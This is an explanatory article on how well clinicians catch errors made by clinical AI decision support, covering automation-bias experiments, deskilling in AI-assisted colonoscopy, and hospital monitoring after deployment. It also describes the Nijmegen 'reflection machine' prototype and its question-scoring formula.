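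Giving their own answer first did not help participants stand by it. Their confidence in that answer fell as the AI got worse, even though their first answers were as good as before, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who had heard that the tool was 96% accurate may have taken each disagreement as a sign that their own performance was slipping.

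The experiment has other limits. Although the paper calls all the participants physicians, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience did not affect the results, but 11 is a small number to judge by. The AI always got worse in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. It also failed faster and more completely than most real systems would, which should have made the failure easier to notice. But participants who doubted the AI could only replay the recording, whereas a doctor with a real patient could also ask about breathlessness, take a blood pressure or order an ultrasound scan of the heart.

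### Plausible errors from a language model

Unlike a classifier that only outputs "abnormal", a language model also gives reasons, which might make its errors easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial on this question, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had each taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.

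Half of the doctors could see the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

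These averages understate the effect because they include three cases for which both groups had good advice. If the doctors with flawed recommendations did as well on those three cases as the other group did overall, their first choice would have been right in about 62% of the three cases with planted errors. That would be a large drop from 90.5%, but the doctors would still often have reached the right diagnosis despite the error. Some of them may never have seen it, since only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read the flawed advice could therefore be larger than the averages indicate.

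Every doctor in the trial had taken a course in AI literacy, so, as Sánchez points out, nobody can tell from the trial whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly, or much worse. Ashoo (2026) nonetheless says in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter article, that the training made no difference.

Ashoo also describes an experiment from September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for "hallucinations", or made-up statements, in medical information from GPT-4o. The clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The task was different from the one in Pakistan, so the results aren't directly comparable, even though these sound far worse. A doctor can miss a false statement in a long answer and still choose the right diagnosis, for example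 if the statement doesn't affect that choice.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the system

Clinicians who use a system for months can also find its errors by seeing what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn from such outcomes. They ran two experiments on doctors recruited through an online survey platform, with 105 and 118 participants after exclusions.

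Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

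In one experiment, patients had a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and a 20% chance without it, whether they were labelled "high sensitivity" or "low sensitivity". Doctors gave it to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients but only 56% of the "low sensitivity" ones. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, although Vinas and colleagues take the correct answer to be 50 for both (70 minus 20).

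The doctors' own decisions made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover but only about 14 of the 30 "low" patients, because fewer of them received the drug. A doctor who noticed this real difference would have wrongly concluded that the labels were accurate. To discover the error, doctors had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. This would be even harder on a real ward, where recoveries can take weeks and patients differ in many other ways.

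In the other experiment the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group, but the correct rating was zero for both. They left an average of 19 "low" patients untreated and could have seen that about 13 of them recovered anyway.

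Part of this may be unrelated to AI, because some doctors may have reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered instead of the difference the drug made. That percentage was 70, which is close to the ratings for the "high" group. But this wouldn't explain why the ratings for the two groups were about 20 points apart in both experiments. That gap is the better evidence that the labels influenced what doctors believed.

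Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern earlier in members of the public, without describing the labels as AI-based. In the later work, doctors who thought the AI more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, did not follow its labels more closely. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Much of what researchers call automation bias is probably a more general tendency to rely on advice and labels when uncertain.

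Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels could have been sensible at first. The participants knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and did not know whether anyone had validated the system. A doctor with relevant knowledge might have questioned the labels sooner.

### Experiments in which clinicians caught most errors

Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care unit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 intensive care doctors a mannequin to examine, a bedside monitor, a paper chart and a "nurse" from the research team. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluids and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the doses that an AI supposedly recommended. For two of the six patients, the recommendation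 was unsafe. One called for a large increase in the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

The researchers asked each doctor whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones. The 92% figure in the paper's summary also counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A colleague would probably have caught the error, so 92% may be a fair estimate for a well-staffed unit, but 83% is the safer estimate for a junior doctor on a night shift with nobody to ask.

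The nurse also tried up to three times, following a script, to persuade each doctor to accept one of the unsafe recommendations. Only two doctors, both junior, changed their minds.

Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, and in a pilot described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of what was safe and unsafe. Participants knew that the AI had done well on past data but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively, a much weaker endorsement than the 96% accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. They were under no time pressure, and for every patient they had to consider whether to stop the AI, which an ordinary prescribing screen may not require.

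They had also chosen their own doses before they saw the recommendation, like the participants who answered first in the heart-sound experiment. Choosing first may have helped more here because a dose is a number, so a doctor can see at once that the recommended dose is several times higher than their own. A doctor who hears a normal heart and reads "abnormal" cannot tell how far apart the two judgements are.

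Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors fit this explanation. They looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe. But they didn't look more often at its explanations, and they didn't go back to the chart or the patient to find out what was wrong. They seem mostly to have recognised a bad dose on sight, so a moderately wrong dose might well have got past them.

The doctors also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of these decisions may have been reasonable, because the best doses for sepsis are unknown and the doctors' own choices varied widely. Still, if unsafe recommendations were rare, most of the recommendations doctors stopped at these rates would be safe. For example, if 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones, as in the simulation, would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations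 and 287 safe ones.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used an AI system's own errors. They first checked its recommendations against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The system improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but was significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions along with this imperfect advice. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the system. These physicians clearly overcame much of the bad advice, but they still missed the optimal treatment in more than 40% of decisions.

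### From the laboratory to the ward

These experiments planted errors at far higher rates than a hospital would knowingly accept. In the main part of the mammogram experiment 30% of suggestions were wrong, in the intensive care simulation a third were, and some of the doctors in Pakistan had planted errors in half of their cases. People who meet so many errors have more reason to become suspicious than clinicians whose system is nearly always right, so the experiments could overstate how often clinicians catch errors in practice. But participants also know that carelessness won't harm a patient, which could make them catch fewer. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

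A trial with a lower rate of harm shows how much the choice of denominator matters. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports on 5,264 readings in which pathologists had help from an AI model. In 477 of them, the pathologist changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one after seeing the AI's answer. Accuracy got worse in 32 readings, and 12 of those, or 0.2% of the total, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

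This is good news about the overall effect of that model, but 0.2% is a share of all readings, and the model was right in most of them. If it had been wrong in 24 readings, the 12 harmful adoptions would mean that pathologists adopted half of its errors, compared with 1% if it had been wrong in 1,200. A hospital that wants to know how well its staff check a system needs to measure how often they catch its errors, because the average over all cases can look excellent even if they catch very few.

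The participants in these experiments, and the information they receive, also differ from those on a ward. Many experiments include students and junior doctors, whose work in hospitals is often reviewed by a senior colleague. Participants usually see one image, one recording or one page of text, while a clinician may know the patient and can order another test. Experiments also tend to stop once the participant has answered. Such an experiment would have counted the surgeon's error in the back-pain case as missed, although a physiotherapist caught it later.

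## What weakens oversight in daily clinical work?

Clinicians on a ward check recommendations in between other work, and the system is usually right, both of which make it hard to keep checking carefully. Over months, clinicians may also lose some of the skill they need for checking, and the system may get worse without anyone noticing.

### Rare errors and full days

Challen and colleagues describe "automation complacency", in which people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are near the end of a shift. A hospital can adjust workloads and shifts, but it would not want to make the system less reliable.

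Suppose a clinician receives 40 recommendations a day and 2% of them are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.98^40, or about 45%. On those days, a clinician who checks every recommendation finds no more errors than one who checks none, so clinicians can't learn from them whether their checking works.

Suppose each check takes two minutes, enough to open a scan or reread a medication list but not to examine the patient again. Forty checks would take 80 minutes, a sixth of an eight-hour day.

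| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors per day | Days with no error | Checking time per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1% | 20 minutes |
| 2% | 0.8 | 45% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 0.2% | 0.08 | 92% | 16 hours 40 minutes |

The last column counts all errors, including missed ones, so a clinician who catches half of them spends twice as long per error caught. That may still be worthwhile if an error could kill someone. But the checks take 80 minutes however good the system gets, and that time has to be taken from other work. A clinician who is short of time will probably cut the checks first, because skipping them leaves no trace, whereas a patient who isn't seen will complain. Shortening each check to 20 seconds would reduce the total to 13 minutes.

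One response is to check low-stakes tasks less. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* proposes that hospitals audit administrative tasks afterwards and keep stronger controls for diagnosis and treatment. This would help a doctor who receives 40 recommendations, 30 of them about paperwork, but not a doctor who receives only drug recommendations.

### The cost of disagreeing

A clinician who does spot a possible error still has to act on it. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst while examining a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. An AI tool flags the same lump as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and perhaps harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy. If the override turns out to be wrong, the patient comes to harm and the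 endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

Accepting a false alarm therefore mostly harms the patient, while much of the burden of overriding it falls on the doctor. The balance is different when the system classifies a case as normal, since a doctor who disagrees can order another test. But the doctor then needs some reason to keep looking, and Challen and colleagues note that automation bias is reportedly strongest in such cases.

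### Override rates

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override a system, but few studies report it. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) covers 50 studies, only four of which gave override rates for alerts (12% to 38%). Six reported how often clinicians used the system at all (45% to 89% of eligible cases).

A high dismissal rate can be sound. Most of the TREWS alerts that clinicians evaluated were false, so dismissing them was usually right. With the comparable criteria at other hospitals, a perfect clinician would have dismissed more than 80%. The 11% of TREWS alerts that received no evaluation, roughly 3,500, are a better sign of trouble. Some of those patients may still have had good care, but the record does not show whether anyone considered the alert.

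A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and clinicians override 120 of the 1,000 (12%), those overrides could include all 20 errors or none. Clinicians who chose their overrides at random would catch two or three errors. The rate alone proves poor oversight only if it is lower than the system's error rate. Clinicians who override 1% of recommendations when 2% are wrong must be missing at least half of the errors, but a hospital can draw this conclusion only if it knows the error rate.

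The hospital can learn more by reviewing past cases. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes an NHS trust that studied disagreements between clinicians and its AI system for detecting fractures, and used the findings to write a checklist for later systems. Disagreements are a sensible place to start, but to find overreliance a hospital also has to review a sample of the cases in which clinicians and the system agreed.

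### Do clinicians lose their skill?

Clinicians who rely on a system for long enough may get worse at the task they are supposed to check. Researchers call this deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

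Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software was on for some dates and off for others, so doctors who now used AI regularly also did many examinations without it. They compared 648 of these unassisted examinations with 795 from roughly the three months before the software arrived, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction to give doctors time to get used to it.

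The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who had never used the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain part of the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the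 patients had been referred. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not rule out that examinations became quicker as the clinics got busier.

Budzyń and colleagues also found that the adenoma detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before they had any AI, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Perhaps the doctors had lost enough skill to cancel out the software's help. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the drop was not deskilling. The researchers lean towards the first explanation and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already suffered from using it.

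van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, object to the word "deskilling". They think doctors may be reallocating their skill, for example by spending less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. This is a reasonable defence of using AI, but it concedes a good deal about oversight, because spotting growths is exactly what a doctor must do to catch the ones the software misses.

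In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, the Polish team called its work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published a larger follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

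| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, they found that little of that gain remained after the doctors stopped using it.

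These results don't contradict the Polish ones as directly as they seem to. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it completely. Among the experienced Norwegians, the average examination in the last phase took place about four months after the average one with AI. A doctor who relaxes because the software will be available again the next day may soon become more alert once it is permanently gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary in this way. If so, it would be less of a problem for a hospital that stops using a system than for one whose system breaks down for an afternoon.

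The Norwegian study could also have missed a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for almost two years on average by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors' growing experience could have affected that result too.

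The studies fit a temporary fall in vigilance better than a lasting loss of skill, and the change in patients may explain some of the Polish result. They all concern one task with one kind of software, so they provide little evidence about whether a doctor who lets a language model suggest diagnoses for five years will still be good at coming up with diagnoses independently.

### What one clinician cannot see

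Even clinicians who keep their skills will struggle to notice a system getting worse. A model can become less accurate even if nobody modifies it, because patients, equipment, coding systems or medical practice have changed. Suppose the error rate in the earlier example doubles from 2% to 4%, and the clinician catches half of the errors. They would then catch about four errors in a five-day week instead of two. But even at the old error rate, they would catch four or more in about one week in seven by chance, so they would have little reason to suspect the system. Most of the doctors in the heart-sound experiment similarly did not notice that their tool was failing.

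Fifty such clinicians together receive 10,000 recommendations a week, and the number of errors they catch would rise from about 100 to about 200. That increase is far larger than chance could plausibly explain, but someone has to add up the clinicians' counts to see it.

A failure that affects only some patients is harder still to spot. Suppose the system is wrong 2% of the time overall, but one patient in 20 belongs to a group for whom it is wrong 20% of the time. In a week, our clinician sees ten of these patients and 190 others, with about two errors in each group. If they catch half, they see one error in each group, which looks like no pattern. The difference becomes clear across 50 clinicians, with about 100 errors among 500 patients in the small group and 100 among the other 9,500. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while it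 deteriorates in one hospital, on one generation of devices or for one group of patients.

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, discusses a real algorithm that used healthcare costs to estimate patients' risk and disadvantaged Black patients. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing the bias, which becomes visible when someone compares the health of Black and white patients with the same score. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, adds that a single reviewer is likely to miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. This makes sense because the narrower the group, the fewer of its members any one clinician sees.

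Similarly, according to Sánchez, nobody noticed during routine use of the Epic Sepsis Model that its predicted risks no longer matched how often sepsis occurred across all patients.

### After a system goes live

A hospital can look for these problems by regularly comparing the system's output with what happened to patients, both overall and for each important group. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also recommends tracking false alarms, overrides and the further tests the system leads to. It advises hospitals to test and approve each software update, and to remain able to suspend the system or go back to the previous version.

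Many hospitals do little to monitor AI once it is in use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a 2024 national sample of American hospitals in which 58.1% did some monitoring after introducing AI. Most of those did not check continuously for drift, and 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment.

Apart from any legal duty, hospitals have a practical reason to monitor decision support systems, because most come with little evidence about patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

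Where monitoring exists, clinicians may have no formal part in it. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot check how the studies were chosen. The studies may also have omitted arrangements that hospitals did have, so the title overstates the finding. But Evans (2026) found a similar gap in the guidance for developing and evaluating these systems, where no framework suggested involving health professionals in surveillance after a product reaches the market.

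Clinicians notice things that a monitoring program may not measure, but their observations are wasted if they don't reach someone who can investigate. A nurse who suspects that a system performs poorly for patients on dialysis cannot prove it from a handful of cases, but an analyst could test the idea in an afternoon if the nurse knew whom to tell. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for situations in which nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring a system and correcting its faults.

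It is also unclear when monitoring should lead to action. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* mentions a COVID-19 model whose score for telling infected from uninfected patients averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. A hospital that suspended the model at 0.66 might have been reacting to noise, while one that waited for a bigger drop might have let a real fault continue. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) lists what should trigger action among the open research questions, along with how to audit subgroups when the correct diagnosis arrives late or is known for only a few patients.

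When doctors act on a wrong prediction, the outcome can make it look correct. Challen and colleagues imagine a system that predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, whose doctors then choose palliative care over treatment that might have cured them. The patients die, and the records appear to confirm the prediction. To find the mistake, the hospital would need to look at similar patients who received the treatment anyway. There may be too few of them if doctors rarely override the system.

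## What is a reflection machine, and how does it choose its questions?

A reflection machine is software that challenges a clinician's decision with a question and does not recommend an answer of its own. A doctor who has just diagnosed flu might see a question about why the patient has no fever, and would then have to work out whether that matters. Haselager and colleagues describe the machine as thinking "against" the human, whereas a decision support system thinks "for" them.

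The idea comes from Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Niels Cornelissen developed an early version for a student thesis, *Falsification Machines* (2021), and a Nijmegen team that included Haselager published a prototype under the current name in 2022. Venhuizen explains the change of name in *The Functional Preference of Policemen when Using a Reflection Machine* (2022). Falsifying a decision means trying to refute it, whereas reflection is meant to make people more aware of their reasons. A police trainee had thought "falsification machine" sounded like a machine for criticising people. Venhuizen also mentions a forerunner from 1989, Kydd's suggestion to challenge users' final decisions to keep them from accepting a computer's output as the truth.

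### From recommendation to final decision

Suppose a parent brings a child with abdominal pain to a general practitioner. The cause could be appendicitis, but it could also be stress or abuse. The doctor examines the child, asks about other symptoms and enters the findings into the computer. The process then has four steps:

1. The decision support system suggests winter flu.
2. The doctor accepts or rejects the suggestion and enters a diagnosis.
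3. The reflection machine shows a question, for example whether the doctor has considered how the child got on at school this week.
4. The doctor keeps the diagnosis or changes it.

The question can be useful even if the doctor changes nothing. If it is about fever and the parents report a high one, the doctor has a better reason to diagnose flu. If there was no fever, the doctor can look for another cause.

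In the heart-sound experiment, half of the participants had to answer before they saw the AI's verdict. A reflection machine used with a decision support system asks its question after the clinician has seen the recommendation and acted on it, so the question may have to overcome an impression the recommendation has made. The advantage is that the question can address the clinician's actual decision, which a prompt shown beforehand cannot.

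### Question or statement, and how often

A reflection machine could also show statements, such as "the child's eating habits have changed, which fits another diagnosis". The Nijmegen team chose questions because they expected them to engage people more. Fischer (2024), in *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, similarly argues against relying on explanations, because they can make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct. An earlier study had found this effect, but the advantage of questions was still a hypothesis.

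In Venhuizen's experiment, a statement led a police officer to change a decision. Nine students and five police officers watched video clips of pedestrians and decided whether to search them for weapons. A program then showed a preset question or statement, and participants could change their decision. One officer decided not to search a person who was walking down some stairs and doing nothing unusual. The program showed a statement that 95% of weapon carriers in the area carried luggage, and the officer switched to a search.

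That was a poor reason to switch, which shows that an accurate prompt can still make a decision worse. In the experiment's fictional population, 70% of people had weapons, and according to another prompt, 90% of passers-by had luggage. If both figures applied to the same crowd, luggage would raise the chance that someone was armed only from 70% to 74%.

The designer also has to choose what triggers a question. The 2022 prototype responds to every decision, which is the simplest rule. A more selective machine could respond when a clinician accepts a recommendation within seconds, or when the decision seems to ignore an important feature. Speed is an unreliable trigger, because an experienced doctor may be quick and right. Haselager and colleagues would also let the machine use the clinician's past decisions and decision style. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective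 AI Engagement* (2026) points out that a system must assess users' competence to adapt to them in this way. It asks who should decide which professionals receive such prompts, and how to avoid implying that they need help to think.

If similar questions appear too often, clinicians may get used to them and stop reading them. Venhuizen compared prompts after half of the decisions with prompts after all of them. None of the students wanted fewer prompts, but one of the officers at first wanted as few as possible because police training had taught him to trust his first thought. As Venhuizen notes, a single session with 20 to 24 clips cannot show how people would feel after months of prompts.

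Both groups rated questions about their own certainty, such as "Are you sure?", as the most relevant. The Nijmegen team had expected specific questions to work better. Venhuizen suggests that people may like the certainty questions because answering makes them more confident in what they already believe, which is nearly the opposite of a reflection machine's purpose.

### What the 2022 prototype contains

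The prototype works on four multiple-choice cases, two medical and two legal. One patient is losing weight involuntarily, and the possible answers are colon cancer, depression, an overactive thyroid and type 2 diabetes. Another has a cough that could come from lung cancer, an airway infection, acid reflux or the blood-pressure drug lisinopril. In the legal cases, the user chooses a ruling on a woman who shot two robbers and on a group of men involved in dropping a stone from a bridge onto a car, killing the driver.

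A fifth-year medical student and a third-year law student helped make the cases realistic. Each medical description includes symptoms that fit all four answers, so there is no correct diagnosis. The decision support system is also imaginary, and the developers picked its recommendations arbitrarily.

The prototype stores its knowledge in a table with a row for each possible answer and a column for each feature. The developers identified the links between answers and features by hand, using the case descriptions and trusted Dutch websites. They wanted each number in the table to represent how often a feature occurs with an answer, but they had no data on this, so they gave each known link a random number between 0 and 1. A zero means that the table has no information about the link. They repeated the whole evaluation 50 times with new random numbers.

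Five modules can propose questions, but the prototype shows the user only one question. Two of the modules are controls, included to test whether the more elaborate ones are worth having.

| Module | What it does | Possible question about the child with suspected flu |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed control | Always asks the same thing | Are you sure? |
| Informed control | Picks something relevant to the case | Is the child teething? |
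| Correctness | Compares the clinician's answer with the system's | Did you consider the situation at school? |
| Consistency | Compares the clinician's answer with the case description | Did you consider that there is no fever? |
| Differential | Compares the clinician's answer with a diagnosis of its own | Has anyone checked for bruises? |

Producing an independent diagnosis was beyond the project's scope, so the developers gave the differential module the decision support system's recommendation instead. In practice, the module does the same thing as the correctness module.

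van Eerdt (2021), in *Falsification machines in medical decision making*, lists five further modules that Cornelissen proposed but did not build. They would warn of dangerous drug combinations, suggest further tests, bring up similar past cases, list the risks and success rate of the clinician's choice, and recommend alternative diagnoses. The last of these would come close to turning the reflection machine into a second decision support system.

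### How the score works

To choose a question, the prototype measures how well the clinician's answer matches whatever a module compares it with:

s(a, b) = 1 − (1 / 2n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here *a* is the clinician's answer, *b* is the case description or another answer, and aᵢ and bᵢ are their weights for feature *i*. The sum covers only the *n* features that have a non-zero weight for the clinician's answer. The score is one minus half the average distance between the two sets of weights. A feature that the case description reports as absent gets a weight between −1 and 0, so two weights can be up to 2 apart, and the score could be negative without the halving.

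Suppose the doctor has diagnosed flu and the consistency module compares this with the description of the child. The weights below are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Weight for flu | Weight in the child's case | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.9 | −0.9 (absent) | 1.8 |
| Tiredness | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Abdominal pain | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Trouble at school | 0 (no information) | 0.8 | Not counted |

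The three distances add up to 2.4, so the average is 0.8. Subtracting half of that, 0.4, from 1 gives a score of 0.6, or 60%. If the child did have a fever, with a weight of 0.9, the first distance would be zero and the score would rise to 90%.

The developers treat this score as the machine's confidence in the doctor's answer, but it is not a probability, so a score of 60% does not mean the child has a 60% chance of flu. The prototype then adjusts the score separately for each feature, so that the question is more likely to be about a feature with a large difference. Here it would be about the missing fever.

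Trouble at school may be the most important fact about this child, but the formula leaves it out because the table has no weight for it under flu. Bruises would be left out for the same reason. The score can include either one only if somebody has thought to enter it under flu in advance. This happens because the score is asymmetric. Comparing flu with stress counts the features known for flu, while comparing stress with flu counts those known for stress. The developers preferred an asymmetric score because it let them experiment more with the modules, but it makes the machine better at detecting what is wrong with the clinician's answer than at detecting findings the answer doesn't explain.

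### Did the modules beat "Are you sure?"

With four options, a blind guess has a 25% chance of matching any given answer. The developers therefore fixed the score of both control modules at 25% and used this as a threshold. A question from another module had to score lower, which meant that the machine's confidence in the user's answer was below chance. If it didn't, the generic question "Are you sure?" would serve just as well.

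About nine tenths of the consistency module's scores were below the threshold, compared with a fifth for the correctness and differential modules, which got identical results because they worked the same way. Cornelissen's thesis had also found that comparing the answer with the case description worked best.

The difference comes partly from how the developers wrote the cases. Each description contains features of all four answers, so some features will conflict with whichever answer the user picks. Real patients' records may also contain conflicting features, but not by design. The formula also puts the correctness module at a disadvantage. Both sets of weights come from the table and range from 0 to 1, so no distance can exceed 1 and the score cannot fall below 50% until the prototype adjusts it for individual features.

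The developers also checked whether the question changed with the user's answer. Ideally, the four possible answers to a case would lead to four different questions. The correctness and differential modules produced between two and four. The consistency module did better but produced four in only one case. Combining modules gave more varied questions.

These tests show that simple software can produce case-specific questions from very little data, but not whether the questions are any good, since no users took part and the weights were random. A module could pass with a question about something every doctor had already considered.

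### When the clinician agrees with the system

The prototype has a serious weakness in the situation its developers designed it for. When the clinician accepts a recommendation, a question could prevent overreliance, but the correctness and differential modules don't produce one. The correctness module compares the recommendation with itself, so every distance is zero and the score is 100%. The differential module received the same recommendation, so it has no basis for a question either.

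Only the consistency module can then produce a specific objection, such as that the patient has no fever, which counts against flu no matter who suggested that diagnosis. If that module also finds nothing, the doctor gets at most a generic "Are you sure?"

In the earlier example, clinicians override 120 of 1,000 recommendations. The correctness module could question all 120 overrides but none of the 880 acceptances. Its questions would also concern the features on which clinician and system differ, so if used alone, the module would push clinicians towards the system's answer. That could still help patients if the system is usually right and many overrides are mistakes. It would reduce disuse but could make overreliance worse.

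The developers recognise the problem and recommend combining the modules. They expect a true differential module, with its own diagnosis, to be most useful in the rare cases where the decision support system is wrong. For this to work, the second diagnosis would have to be right when the first is wrong. If both came from models trained on the same patient records, they might well make the same mistakes, and the differential module would again produce no questions.

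### The back-pain patient again

Haselager and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design in 2023, for surgeons who use the Nijmegen decision tool for chronic low back pain. Specialists often disagree about how to treat such patients, and in 85% to 90% of cases the cause of the pain is unknown. Van Hooff, van Loon and colleagues (2014), in *The Nijmegen Decision Tool for Chronic Low Back Pain*, set out to help decide which patients should see a spine surgeon and which should see a non-surgical specialist. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions, to find indicators that predict how well a treatment will work. Van Hooff, van Dongen and colleagues (2018), in *Can patient-reported profiles avoid unnecessary referral to a spine surgeon?*, then developed statistical models to make these predictions from what patients report before treatment.

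The tool divides outcomes into "responders", whose symptoms have become acceptable to them, and "non-responders", who remain severely disabled and in pain. According to Haselager and colleagues, orthopaedic surgeons find the tool very helpful, though most are aware that it can lead to tunnel vision. Surgery for chronic back pain often has poor results, so surgeons may already be biased against operating, and a low predicted chance of responding strengthens that bias.

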